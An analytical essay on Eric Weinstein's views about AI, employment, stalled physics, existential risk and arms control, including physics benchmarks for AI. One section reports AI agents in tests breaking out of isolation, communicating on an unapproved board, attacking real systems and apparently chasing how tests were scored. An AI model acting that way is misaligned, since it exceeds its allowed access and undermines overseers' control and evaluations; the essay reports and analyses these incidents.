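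*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, 2025) reports that US radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. One reason for this demand is that radiologists spend little more than a third of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for the result. Weinstein's argument is about tasks, but a job usually contains several, and only some of them produce the repetitive data that a model needs.

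Figures for the whole US economy don't show an upheaval yet either. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data centre work had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend.

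Layoff figures may miss some of the jobs lost to AI, because a company can also cut jobs by not hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare workers of different ages. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where AI was doing the work instead of helping people do it, which is what one would expect from Weinstein's chess story. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and pandemic overhiring at technology companies, may account for part of the fall.

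The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even AGI would bring mass unemployment. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he expects more leisure, arriving over a longer period than a year or two, with many jobs still requiring people. Part of his reasoning is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be more productive to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can check 100 insurance claims or answer 10 calls, while a person can check 5 claims or answer 5 calls. The AI is better at both, but it could check 10 claims in the time it takes to answer one call, whereas the person could check only one. The firm therefore does best by giving the calls to the person.

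This works only while computing power is scarce. If the firm can rent a second AI system for less than the person's wage, it will, and the person can keep the job only by accepting lower pay. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Whether Weinstein or Cowen is right depends heavily on how cheap AI becomes.

### His advice to the young

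Weinstein told his son to do the hardest, most technical thing he could, and to be ready to use that ability for something else. His daughter has gone into law, which he thinks will be slow to accept AI lawyers because courts, judges and juries are written into the American founding documents. He told everyone else that a tsunami was coming and to "get your board in the water". He advised them to be flexible, get good at several things and learn to think across disciplines. He did not think schools could help much with what would be left for people to do, because they know how to teach advanced skills but not creativity or genius.

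Events in 2026 have weakened the case for his advice to his son. Few subjects are more technical than pure mathematics, yet AI has advanced faster there than in most ordinary work. Difficulty offers little protection when a computer can check the answer. His reasoning about law looks sounder because it depends on who is allowed to do the work, not how hard it is. Similar limits would protect radiologists for a while. Dentists have the further advantage of doing physical work. He pointed to this in the same interview, saying that he had never seen a humanoid robot do anything useful outside YouTube videos.

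He was also uneasy about telling people to be the best. He said it wasn't healthy for everyone to try to be world-class, and that people should be able to "just have a life". His own forecast makes that difficult, because most people support themselves with ordinary, repetitive jobs.

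## How does he connect the danger of AI with stalled physics?

Weinstein's fears about AI grew out of an older one, that people have gained the power to destroy themselves without becoming any wiser. He dates the change to the few months between November 1952, when the United States tested Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, and early 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. These events gave people power over the nucleus of the atom and the nucleus of the cell. According to The Portal Wiki's *Twin Nuclei Problem*, he introduced the idea to a wide audience in January 2017 on The Rubin Report, a political talk show.

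His other premise is that everyone shares one atmosphere. Germs, radiation and carbon emissions cross borders, he told Bartlett in July 2025, so one bad enough mistake could ruin things everywhere. In the same interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he added "Attention Is All You Need" to the list of dangerous ideas. That 2017 paper, by eight researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

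What these ideas have in common, for Weinstein, is leverage. His most striking example is the virus that causes COVID-19. He said its key ingredient was a stretch of 12 genetic letters, coding for four amino acids, in a genome that has about 30,000 letters. (Scientists still dispute the virus's origin, and the MERS virus has a similar feature but never spread in the same way, so those letters can't be the whole story.)

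The transformer paper is an awkward fit, because nobody who read it in 2017 could have built anything dangerous with it. The models that worry Weinstein also needed years of better chips, more data and billions of dollars. Similarly, knowing the principle of the hydrogen bomb is little use without the nuclear material. An idea's danger depends on the cost of everything else needed to use it, and with AI that cost keeps falling.

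### Boom, vroom, zoom

Weinstein sums up what physics gives people as "boom, vroom, zoom". Boom is weapons, vroom is energy and the wealth that comes with it, and zoom is propulsion, computing and communication. He had already used the phrase with Joe Rogan in May 2026, according to *Joe Rogan Experience #2503*, a summary of the episode.

Weapons, propulsion and energy are hard to separate. Nuclear fission produced a bomb in 1945, and a submarine engine and power stations within about a decade. Starships would pose the same problem even without new physics, because anyone who could send a probe to another star could also aim it at a city. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,000 × (3 × 10⁷)², or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. That is about 108 megatons of TNT, twice the yield of the largest bomb anyone has tested.

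By August 2026 Weinstein had concluded from this that the stall in physics, which he has spent years deploring, may have saved humanity. If physics had kept up its mid-century pace, it might have produced something worse than the hydrogen bomb before people had learned to live with that bomb.

His favourite example of useless physics, the quark, counts against this, because its discovery has led to neither an industry nor a weapon. In 2017 the physicists Marek Karliner and Jonathan Rosner calculated that fusing two bottom quarks would release nearly eight times as much energy as the main fusion reaction in a hydrogen bomb. Karliner was alarmed enough to consider not publishing. But bottom quarks decay in about a trillionth of a second, so nobody can stockpile them. If the discoveries of the past fifty years were too exotic to exploit, as Weinstein says, further discoveries like them might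 also have been harmless.

The stall also did not remove the weapons that already existed, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

This argument also conflicts with his earlier account. In an explanation he wrote on Discord, reproduced by The Portal Wiki, Weinstein says humanity has been living on luck, economic growth and the memory of the Second World War. He says growth ran out around 1972 because science feeds technology and technology feeds markets. If so, the stall removed one of the things that kept the peace. It could have both prevented new weapons and made people poorer and angrier, but to conclude that it saved anyone, he would have to show that the first effect was larger, and he hasn't tried to.

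### New physics as a way out

Weinstein wants the stall to end anyway, because he thinks people need new physics to leave the solar system. "Wisdom cannot be the answer," he wrote on X in April 2019. He said the only hope was the "source code", his name for the ultimate laws of physics.

He explained why in an episode of the British podcast TRIGGERnometry released on 11 February 2026. In the transcript, StationLM's *Is This The End of Humanity?* (2026), he calls the solar system an escape room and Einstein "our jailer". Even if Elon Musk could make the Moon and Mars habitable, people would have only three worlds, which Weinstein thinks is far too few. The nearest star is about four light years away. If a traveller went there and back at just under the speed of light, eight years would pass at home.

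Spreading out over several worlds raises the chance of survival. If a world has a 10 per cent chance of ruin each century, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. With three such worlds, the chance that at least one lasts is 72 per cent, and with ten it is almost 99 per cent.

But relativity rules out only commuting between stars, not settling them, since settlers don't have to come back. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to the nearest star would take a little over 40 years. Building a ship that fast is an extremely hard engineering problem, but it doesn't require replacing Einstein's theory. Weinstein is right that physicists don't regard general relativity as the final theory, but a better one wouldn't necessarily allow faster travel. Quantum field theory, for example, went well beyond the physics of 1905 and kept the same speed limit.

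The numbers above also depend on the worlds failing independently. Faster travel between worlds makes their failures less independent, because ships can also carry warheads and germs. Weinstein seems to accept part of this. He said on TRIGGERnometry that further research might lead to weapons nobody can now imagine, including "time weapons", and that most planets would eventually "go stupid". He told Rogan that everyone dies if Einstein's limit holds, and said of the alternative only that "some of us will live and some of us will die", according to StationLM's transcript.

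### Hannibal Lecter as a consultant

Unlike the other dangers on his list, AI is a product that companies sell to the public. On All-In on 26 August 2026, Weinstein called it "insane" to release AI commercially. He compared Anthropic's model to Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs*, kept in restraints and hired as a consultant. He said that letting people use it at home was like selling a portable nuclear weapon.

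Lecter is the more useful of the two comparisons. In the film, a trainee FBI agent consults him because he understands killers. His advice is good, but he escapes after officials move him to weaker custody, so the danger depends on how well he is restrained.

Some restraints had failed that summer. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected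 them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did.

These cases support Weinstein's worry about restraints, but the agents were not much like Lecter. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-ins also happened while the developers were testing their models, so a ban on selling AI to the public would not have prevented them. The cases are a better argument for tighter control inside the companies.

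The comparison to a portable nuclear weapon is harder to defend. A bomb has one use, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots at home without causing anything like a nuclear explosion. The comparison would be fairer for a future model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. The destructive power would then come from biology, and the AI would supply the skill most people lack.

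David Friedberg, one of the podcast's hosts, replied that copied and open-weight models are already out. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but that doesn't show that it would be safe to release a more capable one. Weinstein had already accepted much of Friedberg's premise. On TRIGGERnometry he said he had asked some of the major players in AI how they would keep secrets from China, and that they had told him they couldn't.

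### The trash can corpus

Weinstein would nevertheless like someone to put a powerful AI to work on physics. He proposes having it read physics' rejected and ridiculed ideas, telling it to assume that string theory is a false trail, and asking it what physicists missed. He suggests that a private Chinese model might do this.

The proposal makes some sense given how LLMs learn. A model trained on published physics picks up the field's judgements along with its equations, and since 1984 much of the literature on uniting gravity with quantum mechanics has favoured string theory. Telling the model not to assume that string theory is the best approach might lead it to ideas that few people have explored.

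Physicists have dismissed good ideas in the past. In 1964 George Zweig proposed what are now called quarks in a report for CERN that no journal published at the time. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed string theory as a theory of gravity, and most physicists ignored the idea until 1984.

The difficulty is telling the good ideas from the rest. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 rejected ideas are sound, and that an AI recognises 90 per cent of the sound ones but wrongly approves 5 per cent of the others. It would recommend 9 good ideas and about 500 bad ones. If it wrongly approved only one bad idea in a thousand, it would recommend about 10 bad ones, and physicists could study the whole list. In mathematics, a computer can achieve such a low error rate by checking proofs. In physics, a calculation can rule out many bad ideas by showing that a theory contradicts itself or known results,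 but only an experiment can show that a consistent theory is true.

Another risk is that the AI will argue for whatever it has been told to assume. Woit complained in a blog page headed *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that while mathematicians were using Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, string theorists were using it to present the first concrete evidence for string theory. If one group can get an AI to help argue for string theory and another can get it to help argue against it, an outsider can learn little from its help about which group is right.

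In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the skill that Weinstein's proposal needs. They gave five AI models 43 problems in which the models had to work out what would follow if the conditions of a theory changed. Without access to outside material, the worst model solved 8 and the best solved 32. Four of the models completed more problems when they could use tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. The best model's result is promising, but each problem had a reference solution, which a search through the trash can would not have.

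### How much physics can AI do?

AI is already very good at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the "conspiracy physics" article, describes the test in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In September, Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, announced preliminary results showing that the leading models had solved about 60 per cent of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent. Raju's team then gave Astra the official answers and asked where it had gone wrong, and it found subtle mistakes in them. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem.

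Only some of that ability is freely available so far. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 54 per cent on the same problems. Judging by this one model, Friedberg's point about models that are already out therefore applies to much less than the best AI can do.

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly different case. They say that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A near-perfect score doesn't contradict that, they explain, because the test begins after physicists have constructed a theory, asked the right questions of it, and turned those questions into calculations.

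AI does much worse when it has to handle a whole project. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists built 56 tasks from their own research in experimental, computational and theoretical physics. An agent had to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write it up. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The agents mostly knew enough physics and carried out the steps correctly, but their reasoning was not rigorous enough and they lacked an expert's intuition.

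Even so, physicists find AI extremely useful. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude took 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation. Andreas Karch, who had contributed one of the faulty answers to Raju's test, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on. 4gravitons, a blog on theoretical physics, describes an AI making a significant next step in an existing research programme for about $1,000. Its author adds that this reveals little about whether AI can make breakthroughs that define a field.

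Existing programmes may therefore benefit first, including string theory, which Weinstein opposes. Edward Witten, the most influential string theorist, has credited Claude in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena, another leading figure, has acknowledged help from OpenAI's models. Cheap calculation also helps outsiders. A physicist with an unpopular theory once needed willing colleagues or students to work out its consequences, but can now get much of that work done for a few dollars. Weinstein could use AI to examine the published mathematical objections to Geometric Unity. AI could make a large difference soon if physics has stalled because nobody would work on good ideas, but faster calculation won't do much if the cause is a lack of data.

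### Cooperation before the next leap

Weinstein wants new physics as a means of escape, fears the weapons it may produce, and expects AI to bring it sooner. The best solution he offers is for rival powers to cooperate before the next leap.

On TRIGGERnometry, Weinstein came closest to proposing an AI policy. One of the hosts argued that nobody could stop AI development, because someone would carry on even if the whole world agreed to stop. Weinstein answered that people in the 1950s would have said the same about a ban on nuclear tests. He also cited the ban on biological weapons and said that humanity had scared itself into cooperating before.

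History partly supports him. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened all three. But the treaty worked partly because atmospheric tests are hard to hide. France and China didn't sign it and kept testing above ground, China until 1980. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

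AI falls somewhere between these cases. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for, but a finished model can be copied like any other file. Weinstein said that chips might turn out to be the bottleneck, or that someone might find a way to manage with fewer. He didn't say what an AI treaty should forbid or who would check.

Another reason he thinks control is possible is that dangerous knowledge doesn't always spread. He recited the recipe for gunpowder on the programme and predicted that listeners would forget it. A similar case came up in August 2025, when he questioned Grok, the chatbot on X, about secrecy in physics. Grok mentioned John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear bomb from public information in 1976, according to The Portal Wiki's *Freeman Dyson*. Phillips had no plutonium, and nothing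 came of the design. But forgetfulness is poor protection once everyone has an AI that can supply the recipe and explain the difficult steps.

Weinstein thinks fear makes people cooperate, so he has called for rare above-ground nuclear tests to remind everyone what the weapons do. He admits the tests have terrible consequences. They would also break the 1963 treaty that he cites as a model.

Cooperation also requires wisdom, which he ruled out as the answer in 2019. If he was right, it is hard to see why governments would be wise enough to agree on AI and on weapons that nobody has invented yet. Even a treaty might not be enough. He told TRIGGERnometry that in the race between America and China "the other guy may become the AI itself".

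His plan for the trash can corpus makes agreement even harder. If a private Chinese model found the missing physics, its owners would have good reason to keep it secret, and the leap would come before the cooperation. Governments could instead confine the strongest models to a few guarded laboratories, which would fit the Lecter comparison, since Lecter gives his advice from a cell. But someone would then have to decide which physicists could consult the AI and which theories it should work on, and Weinstein has argued for years that the people who make such decisions in physics can't be trusted with them.
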